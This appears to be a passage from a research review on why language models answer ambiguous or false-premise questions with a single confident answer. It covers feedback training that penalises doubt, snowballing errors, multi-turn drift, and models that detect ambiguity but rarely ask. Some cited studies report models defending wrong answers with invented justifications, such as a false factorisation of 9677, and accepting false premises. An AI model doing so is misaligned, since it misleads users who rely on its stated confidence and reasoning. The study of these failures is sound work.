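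*The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay, instead blames post-training, arguing that its rewards favour fluent, assured answers whether or not they are true. In one of its examples, a commercial model gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM. The model apologised and explained that it had no access to real-time data only after the user questioned the answer. Training on web text could also explain this example, since people on the web answer that question with a time.

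Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They gave multiple-choice questions to nine chat models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked for such expressions, 65% of answers contained them, and most of the models used words such as "I'm certain" more often than words such as "maybe". Answers that expressed certainty were right more often (53%) than those that expressed doubt (32%), but nearly half of the "certain" answers were wrong.

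Zhou and colleagues then compared models at different stages of training. Base models and a model trained only on example answers used more expressions of doubt than of certainty. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback did the opposite. In this method, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

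The researchers also tested an open reward model on the openings of answers to questions about capital cities:

| Opening | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain, such as "It's" | 4.03 |
| Certain, such as "I'm certain it's" | 0.82 |
| Doubtful, such as "I think it's" | −1.86 |

The reward model clearly penalised doubt, but it also scored plain statements well above emphatic ones.

Human preferences were much less lopsided. In the datasets used to train that reward model, 5.02% of the answers raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose expressed doubt. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. Raters disliked doubt a little but didn't prefer certainty. Some of the dislike may have been justified, because the comparison didn't control for content and doubtful answers may have been less accurate or complete. One of the four datasets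 was synthetic, so the differences don't come purely from human judgements.

These results are easier to reconcile if a plain statement counts as confident. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people saw only the opening words of an answer and chose whether to rely on it. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. Pretraining text could therefore teach a model to answer plainly by default, and feedback training could then make it less likely to express doubt when a prompt invites it. This is the most plausible reading of the evidence, but the models date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since changed their methods. Feedback training can also make a model more likely to admit ignorance, depending on which answers are rewarded.

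### What would cleaner data change?

Removing false statements from training data should reduce imitative falsehoods, as the experiment by Alber and colleagues suggests by showing that adding false statements increased errors. Removing them all is hard because a page that corrects a misconception usually repeats it. Some errors also come from text that isn't mistaken, such as fiction. When Lin and colleagues asked how to defend yourself against a suspected vampire, GPT-3 recommended inviting the vampire in and staking it, which would be unremarkable in a novel. A developer would not want to delete all fiction, so the model has to learn when a question calls for literal truth.

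Cleaning can also remove old pages or label them with dates, but it can't add information about events that happened after the corpus was collected or things people never wrote down. Correcting reporting bias and thin regional coverage requires new text. A filter that keeps only polished, encyclopedic pages could make both problems worse by discarding everyday conversation and small local sites.

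Removing every false statement from web text would not remove its confident tone, because plainly worded true statements would remain. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding podcasts, news transcripts and conversations between peers to the training data, where people use a wider range of hedges, and training raters to notice their bias against expressions of uncertainty. Learning more ways to hedge would not by itself teach a model when to hedge.

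## Why does an ambiguous question get one specific answer?

A model that has learned to answer plainly will often do so even when a question has several right answers. The user then sees one of them, with no sign that the question was unclear.

### What questions leave open

Su and Cardie sort ambiguous questions into six main kinds:

| Kind | What the question leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|
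| Time | The date or period | "Who was the president?" |
| Identity | Which bearer of a shared name | "Who is Ben Stone?" (several unrelated characters) |
| Version | Which form of one work | "Who played Annie?" (films of 1982, 1999 and 2014) |
| Scope | The level of detail | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" (Europe, the Western Front or a single battle) |
| Meaning | The sense of the words | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" |
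| Place | The country or region | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" (different dates in the US and the UK) |

A question can belong to more than one kind. The answer to "Who was the president?" depends on place as well as time.

The list was made for questions about facts, but requests to do a task can leave out other things. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) took 750 programming tasks and made each one unclear in three ways. It removed the goal or a technical requirement, or replaced a precise term with a vague one. If a user asks for a program that sorts a list but doesn't give the order, the model must either ask or pick an order, because the program can't run without one.

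*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) distinguishes between gaps that are obvious from a question's wording and gaps that only someone who knows the subject would notice. Anyone can see that "Who won?" is incomplete, and the natural response is a general request for more detail. But "Who played Annie?" looks complete to someone who has heard of only one film, and a useful clarifying question would have to name the other films.

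### How often real questions are ambiguous

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) examined 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. The questions came from an existing collection, which researchers had used assuming that each question had a single answer. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer. When they found more than one, they rewrote the question to fit each answer, changing as little as possible.

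In the two parts of the collection reserved for testing, 51% and 56% of the questions had more than one answer. In the training part, 47% did, probably because only one annotator worked on each question and missed some answers. Each test question had two annotators and a third person who checked their work.

Many of the ambiguities became clear only during the search. For example, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" has two possible answers, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. Another user asked how many sacks Clay Matthews had in his career. Two American football players have that name, a father with 69.5 sacks and a son with 91.5. In a sample of 100 questions, the most common problem was an unclear event (39%), followed by an unclear property (27%), such as whether a count of episodes includes a special.

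The finding that half of all questions are ambiguous depends on a strict standard. Most people who ask when a film came out would be happy with the date it reached cinemas. But the annotators probably missed some readings. Min and colleagues compared the answers of annotators who had worked separately and found agreement of only 60.8, where 100 means identical lists.

AmbigQA also treats all the answers to a question as equally plausible. It doesn't record how many searchers wanted each one, so it doesn't show how often a single answer would satisfy them.

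### One answer from three readings

Details in a prompt can shift the weights a model gives to the possible readings. But "Who played Annie?" fits all three films equally well, so the weights stay near the prior.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 60% of the training text about who played Annie concerns the 1982 film, which people have had the longest time to write about, and that half of the users who ask the question mean the most recent film.

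| Film | Actress | Weight from training text | Share of users who mean it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Aileen Quinn | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.180 |
| 1999 | Alicia Morton | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| 2014 | Quvenzhané Wallis | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.075 |

If the model always gives its most probable answer, it names Quinn and is right for the 30% of users who mean the 1982 film. If it samples, its chance of being right is the sum of the last column, or 30.5%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 lowers this to 29.6%. Picking one of the three films at random would do slightly better, at 33.3%. The model gives "Aileen Quinn" a probability of 60%, twice the share of users for whom that answer is right.

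This model would name the right actress for any of the three films if the question gave the year. Its 60% confidence in Quinn is also calibrated on its training text, because 60% of the passages that don't state the film are about her. Minimising cross-entropy would therefore not change its answer, and neither would training on more text of the same kind. A rule that makes the model abstain when its confidence is below 50% would still allow the answer, although it is wrong for 70% of users.

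That 70% error rate has two causes. If the model's weights matched what users mean, it would answer "Quvenzhané Wallis" and be right half the time. The mismatch between the training text and what users mean accounts for 20 percentage points of the error. The other 50 come from the missing information, which no single answer can avoid. A reply that listed all three actresses with the years of their films would serve every user.

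A reply of just "Aileen Quinn" gives no hint of the other films, but "Aileen Quinn played Annie in the 1982 film" at least lets a user who meant another one notice the problem.

A model can't recover the missing information by rewording the question. In *No One Size Fits All*, Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite questions from a range of standard tests before answering them. When they told it to resolve vague references using only the question itself, average accuracy fell from 68.1% to 66.1%. Most of these questions were probably clear already, so this is only an indirect test. One question was unclear about the lower end of a range, and GPT-4o chose a reading without saying so and counted 8 whole numbers. A rewrite that added detail spelled out the range and led to the expected answer, 9. On average, however, rewrites of that type lowered accuracy to 61.9%, as one would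 expect if the added details are often guesses.

The Annie example is simpler than real cases. Earlier messages or a word such as "new" may make one film more likely, and post-training may bring a model's weights closer to what users mean. Many models also lack some of the answers. Without documents, GPT-4.1 answered every clarified version correctly for only 21.4% of the ambiguous questions that Su and Cardie tested.

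### How an early choice binds later text

A model's own words become part of the text that it continues. Before the model answers the question about Annie, it gives the 1982 film a weight of 0.60. Once it has written "Aileen", that weight is close to 1, because the name fits only that film. The model then continues as if the user had specified the 1982 film. If the user next asks who directed the film, the model will probably name John Huston, who directed the 1982 version, even if the user meant the one from 2014.

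Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied this effect with questions that were clear but hard to answer in one step. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first asked whether a number was prime, the second whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the third whether a list of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 98% of the time and GPT-4 96% of the time, before writing any reasoning. ChatGPT was right on only about 40% of the questions, and GPT-4 on about 17%.

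When the models answered wrongly, they then justified their answers with false claims. GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. In a separate conversation, it answered that 13 was not a factor of 9677. Across the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when the researchers presented them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The researchers call this snowballing, because an early mistake leads to further mistakes that the model would not otherwise make.

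These percentages may overstate how often the models recognised their errors. The correct reply to the checks was usually "no", since the factor, the senator's degree or the flight did not exist, so a model that tends to say "no" would do well on them. But this tendency doesn't explain why the models asserted the same claims in their original answers.

The models made far fewer errors when asked to think step by step before answering. They made none on the senator questions and were wrong on at most 10% of the prime number questions and 30% of the flight questions. When GPT-4 still failed, its reasoning almost always contained snowballed claims, so an early mistake in the reasoning could have the same effect as an early "No".

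Many newer models write out their reasoning by default, which makes this failure less likely. A model that reasons first could identify the other two films before choosing one, although it still couldn't determine which film the user had in mind.

### Assumptions made early in a conversation

People often explain what they want over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how models perform when the details arrive gradually. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic, and split each instruction into pieces.

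In one arithmetic problem, Jay wants to make 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he needs 5 hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other facts one at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting might say 3 hours.

GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. The researchers tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times in each condition, more than 200,000 conversations in total. On average, models scored 39% lower when the details arrived gradually than when they had the full instruction from the start. The paper's introduction instead gives a fall from 90% to 65%, a relative drop of 28%. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting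 the instructions lost little information.

On the programming and arithmetic tasks, models did much worse if they attempted an answer early:

| When the first attempt came | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

Laban and colleagues suggest that an early answer contains wrong assumptions, which conflict with what the user says later. The table alone doesn't prove this, because the researchers didn't control when a model answered, and some problems may be harder and also lead models to answer early.

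A second experiment, on four of the tasks, provides better evidence. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one message and 59.1 when they arrived gradually. When the simulated user added a final message that repeated everything, the score rose to 76.6. This was still 14 points lower than in the first case, although GPT-4o again had all the information in one message. The main difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's own attempts. Parts of those attempts also seem to remain in the final answers, which were 20% to 300% longer than answers to a single full message.

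Splitting a task across several messages isn't enough to cause the problem. When researchers had two models translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, performance hardly changed. The earlier translation stayed valid as new sentences arrived, whereas learning that snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, rather than to a lack of ability. The same models scored high when a single message included all the details, which supports this explanation.

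Laban and colleagues expect worse results in practice because their simulated users always supplied every detail in the end, which real users may not do. But real users can object to a mistaken assumption as soon as they see it, and the tested models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Questions with a false premise

An ambiguous question has at least two true answers, so a model that picks one may be right, but a question with a false premise has no true direct answer under any reading. For example, "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" assumes that power plants store current, which they don't. The model has to correct that premise, because neither judging the likelihood of each reading better nor asking which power plant the user means would help.

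In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) measured how common questions with false premises are on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They relied on the most popular reply to each question because they expected it to be correct and to point out any false premise. Two annotators judged whether the reply pointed one out, and a third settled disagreements. Of 8,466 questions, 26% contained a false premise.

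In a sample of 50 of these questions, the most common type contained a false statement about what something does, as the power plant question did. Others assumed a false cause. For example, one person asked why modern technology can't reproduce Roman concrete or Greek fire, but the replies explained that they are hard to reproduce because the recipes were lost.

The proportion depends heavily on where the questions come from and how a false premise is defined. Fewer than 5% of the Google questions in the collection behind AmbigQA have a false premise, which Yu and colleagues attribute to heavy filtering. Another study of the same Reddit forum found 10%, because it didn't count questions whose premise was only partly wrong. People visit the forum to ask about things they don't understand, so false premises may be more common there than in questions to a chatbot.

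A false premise can be hard to separate from an ambiguity. One user asked what takes up the missing 70 gigabytes on a one-terabyte disk. The false premise that space is missing comes from an ambiguous unit, because the disk's maker counts in powers of 1,000 and the computer in powers of 1,024.

Unlike an ambiguous prompt, which leaves the right reading open, a false premise steers the model towards a wrong answer. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) groups false premises with snowballing because in both cases misleading text already in the conversation strengthens the link to a wrong answer. With a false premise, that text comes from the user.

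Small open models seem to have little defence against questions with false premises. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) gave several of them 500 questions with sound premises and 500 with false ones, all from CREPE. The models answered both kinds equally fluently. When the researchers asked directly whether the premise was sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average score of 0.93 and the others only slightly less, 0.84.

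Larger models do better but still accept many false claims. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into prompts with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. They tested models including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro in December 2025.

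With reasoning turned on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level. These figures include neutral replies as well as agreement. At the strongest level, some models may have argued for the claim because they were instructed to rather than because they were misled. Reasoning helped only modestly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rejected 68.6% of the false claims without it and 73.7% with it.

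Sathyanathan and colleagues then read 240 responses in which two open models had supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model expressed doubt during its reasoning. In most of those cases it also made small errors while gathering evidence, then built on them until it reached a confident conclusion. This resembles the snowballing described in 2023, except that the first mistake occurs within the reasoning.

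According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, the newer Claude Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates come from a different set of questions, so they can't be compared directly with those of Sathyanathan and colleagues.

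## How much error does missing information in a prompt cause?

A model that picks one reading of a vague question will sometimes pick one the user didn't mean. Vague questions may also be harder in other ways, so comparing error rates on vague and clear questions doesn't show how many errors this causes. Researchers have therefore tried adjusting for those other differences, rewriting vague questions to make them clear, and removing information from clear ones.

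### Comparing vague and clear questions

In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for features of a question's wording that correlate with wrong answers. They took 369,837 questions from 13 existing test sets and had GPT-4o label each one for 17 features, such as whether it was specific and whether it contained a negation. GPT-4o then answered six paraphrases of each question, in case it had memorised the original. They scored each answer against a reference answer, combining a language model's verdict with two measures of how similar the wording was. They called a question safe if GPT-4o got every paraphrase right, borderline if it got one to three wrong, and risky if it got four or more wrong.

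Because these categories have an order, the researchers used ordinal logistic regression:

log odds of falling in a category worse than k = η − τₖ

Here η is the sum of the coefficients of a question's features. The two thresholds τₖ separate safe from borderline and borderline from risky. Lack of specificity has a coefficient of 0.868, so it multiplies the odds by e^0.868, or 2.38. A question with a 20% chance of being risky would have a 37% chance if it were also vague. The model assumes the multiplier is the same at both thresholds, so a 50% chance of being at least borderline would rise to 70%.

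The last column of the table compares questions that are similar in their other features and in the test sets they come from.

| Feature | Example of a question that has it | Odds multiplied by | Adjusted change in the chance of being risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | "Tell me about Tesla." | 2.38 | +21.2 points |
| Negation | "Why didn't the test run?" | 1.36 | no estimate |
| Unclear reference | "Is he the same person who founded the company?" | 1.24 | +5.9 points |
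| Answerability | "Who wrote The Road?" | 0.33 | no estimate |

The multipliers come from a version of the statistical model that doesn't account for which test set a question belongs to. Of the questions GPT-4o had to answer in its own words without a passage, 44.5% were risky, compared with 8.0% of those it answered from a passage. If vague questions are more common in the harder format, part of the 2.38 multiplier reflects the format. The adjusted estimates remove that influence, and a second adjustment method gave similar figures of 19.9 points for lack of specificity and 7.1 for unclear reference.

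Negation and answerability have no adjusted estimate because Watson and colleagues found too few comparable questions. Of the questions, 93% were answerable, and the rest differed from them in many other ways. The link between answerability and correct answers also comes partly from how the questions were labeled. GPT-4o was told to call a question unanswerable if it asked for a forecast, an opinion or something nobody knows, and such questions rarely have a reference answer that a model could be expected to match. The evidence on negation is weak, since its rank correlation with risk was only 0.03 and the researchers list complex negation in their introduction among the features with little connection to hallucination.

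None of these figures shows that vagueness causes errors, and Watson and colleagues describe their evidence as quasi-causal at best. They adjusted only for the features they measured, which did not include how rare a fact is. GPT-4o also labelled the same questions it answered. It might label a question about an obscure band as vague because it had never learned of the band, and it would get that question wrong however clearly the user phrased it. The researchers expect labelling mistakes to weaken the associations rather than create them, but this is true only if the mistakes are unrelated to what GPT-4o knows.

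### Rewriting vague questions

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, changed questions and measured the effect on the answers. They first had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, sort 3,824 questions from four test sets into fully specified and underspecified. It classed as underspecified 15.9% of the quiz questions from TriviaQA and 53.4% of the questions from FRAMES, which require a model to combine several facts.

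These shares are rough. The classifier was right on 77% of 150 questions that an expert had checked, and on 71% of 855 questions with labels from earlier studies. If 20% of a test set were underspecified and the classifier were right 77% of the time on both underspecified and fully specified questions, it would flag 34% of the set. Its false alarm rate must be lower on TriviaQA, where it flagged less than 16% of questions, but nobody has measured its accuracy on each set.

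Some of the flagged questions are clear but hard. One is who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a famous Hungarian composer born in 1811. The composer is Franz Liszt, and the question has only one sensible reading. The classifier flagged it because the cause of the father's death is supposedly disputed.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the flagged questions, and each model answered the versions that the other had written. A language model judged how well the answers agreed with the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100:

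| Test set | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini, original | Gemini, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58.0 | 73.4 | 54.9 | 68.1 |
| HotpotQA | 42.2 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 60.5 |
| TriviaQA | 84.3 | 92.8 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| FRAMES | 27.2 | 51.5 | 42.0 | 54.6 |

The scores rose by 3.3 to 24.3 points. A second score, based on shared words, also rose in every case except Gemini on TriviaQA, where it fell from 76.0 to 74.4.

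The gains are hard to interpret because the rewriting models were given the reference answers and instructed to write questions that those answers would settle without dispute. Some use of the answer is unavoidable, since nothing else shows which reading the question's author intended. It can also be harmless. For example, changing "Who played Annie?" to "Who played Annie in the 2014 film?" specifies the film, but a model must still identify the actress.

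Other rewrites gave away part of the solution. One FRAMES question asks who was King of Siam during the sixth deadliest single-day terrorist attack in US history. The rewrite names the attack, the Bath School bombing of 18 May 1927, so the model no longer has to work out which attack ranks sixth. Another question asks for the informal name that covers Rutgers and many of the Ivy League universities. The answer is "colonial colleges", and the rewrite includes the fact that the universities date from the colonial period.

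Rewriting can also fit a question to a faulty reference answer. Asked for the richest club in "the championship", GPT-4o named Leicester City, but the reference answer is Manchester City. GPT-4o's answer was arguably better, because the Championship is the second tier of English football, where Leicester has played recently and Manchester City has not played for more than two decades. The rewritten question asks about revenue in the Premier League, the top tier, and GPT-4o then gave the expected answer.

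Huang and colleagues checked for leaks by measuring how many words the rewritten questions shared with the answers. The overlap was small, about 0.11 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. But this check can't detect the leak in the Siam question, because "Bath School bombing" and "King Prajadhipok" have no words in common. A better test would be to rewrite questions that were already clear, again with the answers in view. Any rise in scores on those questions would show how much the rewrites leak.

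Huang and colleagues fairly call their result an upper bound on what clearer questions could achieve, because a system that has only the user's words is unlikely to achieve gains as large as those in the table. Cho and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly when GPT-4o rewrote their questions without seeing the answers, though most of those questions were probably clear already.

### Removing the referent from a clear question

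An experimenter can avoid giving hints by deleting part of a clear question. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) did this with 142 factual questions. They removed the main person, thing or event each question was about and kept the same answer key. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They compared each edited question with its original, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the result. They registered their hypotheses before scoring any answers.

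Five open models answered both versions, which gave 710 responses to each:

| Response | Complete question | Referent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification, or no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |

Removing the referent nearly halved the share of correct answers but did not increase the share of wrong ones. The models asked for clarification in many cases where they had previously answered, whether correctly or incorrectly. Among the questions they still answered, the share they got wrong, called selective risk, rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

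Selective risk can also change because models answer a different set of questions, so Sadi and colleagues looked at the 469 cases in which a model answered both the complete and the shortened version of a question. In 97 cases the model was right on the complete version and wrong on the shortened one, and in 20 the reverse was true. These two numbers should have been about equal if the missing referent had made no difference. The net difference of 77 cases means that the error rate on the same questions rose by about 16 percentage points. This is more than the 13-point rise in selective risk because the models tended to ask for clarification on questions they more often got wrong even in full.

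The researchers also report that removing the referent multiplied the odds of an error by 4.12 for a given question, while the pooled figures from the same data give a multiplier of only 1.69. The pooled multiplier is lower because it includes many questions so easy or so hard that the models gave the same result on either version. The effect also varied by model. Selective risk rose from 41.7% to 60.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 40.7% to 43.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

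Users would have had little warning that an answer was wrong. Across complete and shortened questions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no clear hedge such as "I think" or "might". This figure overstates the models' confidence a little, because the researchers did not count "likely" or "generally" as hedges. Models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to shortened questions and 22.3% of those to complete questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Models named the referent they had assumed, or pointed out that something was missing, in only 27 of their 471 attempted answers to shortened questions.

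The share of clarification requests depends on a correction the researchers made after scoring. The two raters had marked most of these requests as wrong answers, although under the scoring rules they should have counted as abstentions. Sadi and colleagues reviewed the replies with help from an AI system and changed 247 labels, 238 of them on shortened questions. All but one of the 239 responses in the bottom right cell of the table come from this correction. Under the original labels, the error rate on shortened questions would have been as high as 68%. The correction is not a reason to suspect that the researchers exaggerated the result, because it follows the registered rules and makes the effect smaller, and they published the original labels. It shows that an error rate can depend heavily on whether scorers count a clarification request as a failure.

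A more serious limitation is that the answer key stayed the same after the referent was removed from the question. "Lakota" is a reasonable answer to a question about "this chief", since Sitting Bull was Lakota, but it is marked wrong because the expected answer is still "Apache", Geronimo's people. A model that happens to say "Apache" gets credit, although nothing in the prompt points to Geronimo. Some of the shortened questions still narrow down the answer a good deal and others hardly at all, so the 16 points are an average over very different cases.

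Fourteen of the 142 questions were also flawed because they refer to a list of options that the models never saw. Excluding them raised selective risk from 34.1% to 48.8%. The models ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. They still asked for clarification much more often than the models in Su and Cardie's tests, probably because a phrase such as "this chief" is visibly incomplete.

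### Code, images and research reports

In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) found that the effects on programming tasks ranged from very small to very large. On 378 short Python tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's first program passed all the tests 79.7% of the time. This fell to 44.0% when the description was ambiguous, 39.1% when it left out a requirement and 12.9% when it contradicted itself. On two other sets of tasks, the pass rate fell by only 5.0 and 2.3 points, probably because those descriptions include examples of correct inputs and outputs that make up for the missing details. Asking again often failed to reveal the problem. For 23% to 55% of the unclear short tasks, depending on the model and the type of gap, all ten programs a model wrote behaved the same way and were wrong. In one task from the original set, the program had to find the maximum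 value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude's programs always returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest whole number.

Questions about images often leave out even more, because people expect the picture to supply the context. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) collected 653 such questions from Korean online communities and paired each with an explicit version, written by GPT-5.1 and checked by people. The explicit versions raised the scores of six models by 7.8 to 21.7 points. GPT-5 went from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano from 21.2% to 43.0%. Web search raised GPT-5's score on the original questions by 7.6 points, compared with 9.6 for the explicit versions. However, the explicit versions also did some of the interpretation for the models. One user asked whether there were more baby dragons besides the three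 in a picture, and the explicit version named the game, Genshin Impact, and the character who assigns the quest. A model that knew the game well enough could perhaps have recognised it from the picture, so part of the gain reflects a failure to use evidence already in the prompt.

Research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations, tend to produce well-sourced answers to the wrong question. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied 176 cases in which researchers added information to a request after seeing an agent's first answer. The first request lacked the scope, such as a period or place, in 45% of cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from requests in three test sets and judged three agents' reports against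 the complete requests. Removing the scope or the technical terms significantly lowered the scores of most agents on most of the sets, while removing preferences mattered less. In the two agents whose citations were tested, the share of citations that supported their claims changed by between −2.9 and +4.7 points, and no change was statistically significant. Wen and colleagues conclude that missing information doesn't lead to more hallucination, but they checked only claims with citations.

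### Model error or unstated intention?

Missing information seems to add roughly 15 to 20 percentage points of error on the questions it affects. The best estimate is the 16 points from the paired experiment, because that design controls for difficulty and reveals nothing about the answer. Watson and colleagues' adjusted figure is about 20 points, but it measures something slightly different, the chance that a model fails on most paraphrases of a question. Both figures are averages, and the results for code show that individual cases can differ widely from them. A missing detail may do almost no harm if the rest of the prompt still determines the answer.

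The effect on a model's overall error rate is smaller, because most test questions are already specific. In Watson and colleagues' data, 31.3% of all questions were risky and 17.9% lacked specificity. Even if vagueness caused the whole 21-point difference, making every question specific would lower the share of risky questions only to about 27.5%. Real users may leave out more information than test writers do, so the reduction in everyday use could be larger.

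The paired experiment also allows a rough breakdown of the errors by cause. The models gave 245 wrong answers to shortened questions. In 97 cases, about 40%, the same model answered the complete question correctly, so it had the fact and lacked only the user's intention. Some of these differences are probably chance effects of the changed wording, since in 20 other cases the model answered only the shortened question correctly. Subtracting those 20 leaves 77, or about 31%. For nearly all of the other wrong answers, the model also got the complete question wrong. On this evidence, a missing referent accounts for about a third of the errors, and the rest come from gaps in the models' knowledge, other model failures and flaws in the questions.

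That third is a mismatch with an intention the prompt didn't state, which is different from a false statement. "Lakota" is a true answer about Sitting Bull, and a program that returns the largest number in a list does what its description asked for. To separate such answers from false ones, researchers would need an answer key that lists every reasonable reading, like the one Min and colleagues made for AmbigQA. They could then count answers that are false on every reading separately from answers that are true on a reading the user didn't intend. Neither the paired experiment nor the study of code reports these counts.

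A richer answer key would not fix the whole problem. An answer of just "Lakota" is still unsupported because the prompt gave no reason to prefer one chief to another. The model could at least have named Sitting Bull.

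## Do models notice ambiguity, and why do they answer anyway?

A model has to detect that a question is ambiguous before it can ask which chief the user means or name the one it has assumed. Su and Cardie tested whether ten models can do this with 1,000 AmbigQA questions. The models first answered the questions, and another model, GPT-5-nano, sorted the answers by whether they contained a refusal, a clarifying question or an actual answer. In a separate test, the ten models received a definition of ambiguity and labelled each of the same questions ambiguous or unambiguous.

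Eight of the ten models labelled 60–80% of the ambiguous questions correctly. Yet seven of the ten answered more than 95% of the same questions, and none asked for clarification on more than 4.9%. Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing".

### How much do the models notice?

The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, which weakens the labels as evidence of knowledge. The table covers six of the ten models. Its third column is for versions of the ambiguous questions rewritten to allow only one reading.

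| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Rewritten questions called ambiguous | Clarification requests on ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 65.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 37.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 61.5% | 4.9% |
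| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 49.4% | 1.9% |

The ten models had to label questions as ambiguous or clear. Each model's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, was between 51% and 62%, compared with 50% for random labels. Qwen2.5-14B labeled questions ambiguous almost equally often in both groups. GPT-4 called nearly everything clear.

The rewritten questions are a fairer test because they keep the topic the same. All ten models called them ambiguous less often than the originals, by 7 to 23 percentage points. So the models do respond to the missing detail, although they may partly rely on the rewritten questions being longer. Some of the apparent bias may come from the test itself. AmbigQA's annotators missed some readings, so a few of the "clear" questions are probably ambiguous. The prompt also defined a question as ambiguous if it could refer to different periods or contexts, a definition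 that a model could apply to many ordinary questions.

This imprecision affects how a model should act on its judgement. If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have asked about roughly 650 of the 1,000 questions. The annotators considered about 220 of those clear.

In this study, a reply counts as an answer whether it lists all three actresses who played Annie, names the film it assumes, or just says "Aileen Quinn". The share of replies that guess a meaning without saying so could therefore be well below 95%. GPT-5-nano's labels are also inconsistent. By its labels, GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, never refused and asked for clarification on 0.3%, yet only 91.7% of the replies were marked solely as answers. Errors of this size could hide some clarifying questions, but such questions would still be uncommon.

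Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked noticeably more often when the question was ambiguous (2.3%, compared with 0.2% for clear questions).

Models may still detect some flaws in prompts without acting on them. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, found that models' internal activity distinguishes possible from impossible maths and coding problems, even though the models often answer the impossible ones.

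### Why some models ask more often

Sadi and colleagues found that models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the questions with a missing referent. Their experiment differed from Su and Cardie's in several ways, probably the most important being how obvious it was that information was missing. A reader can see that "this chief" is incomplete, but "Who played Annie?" looks like a complete question.

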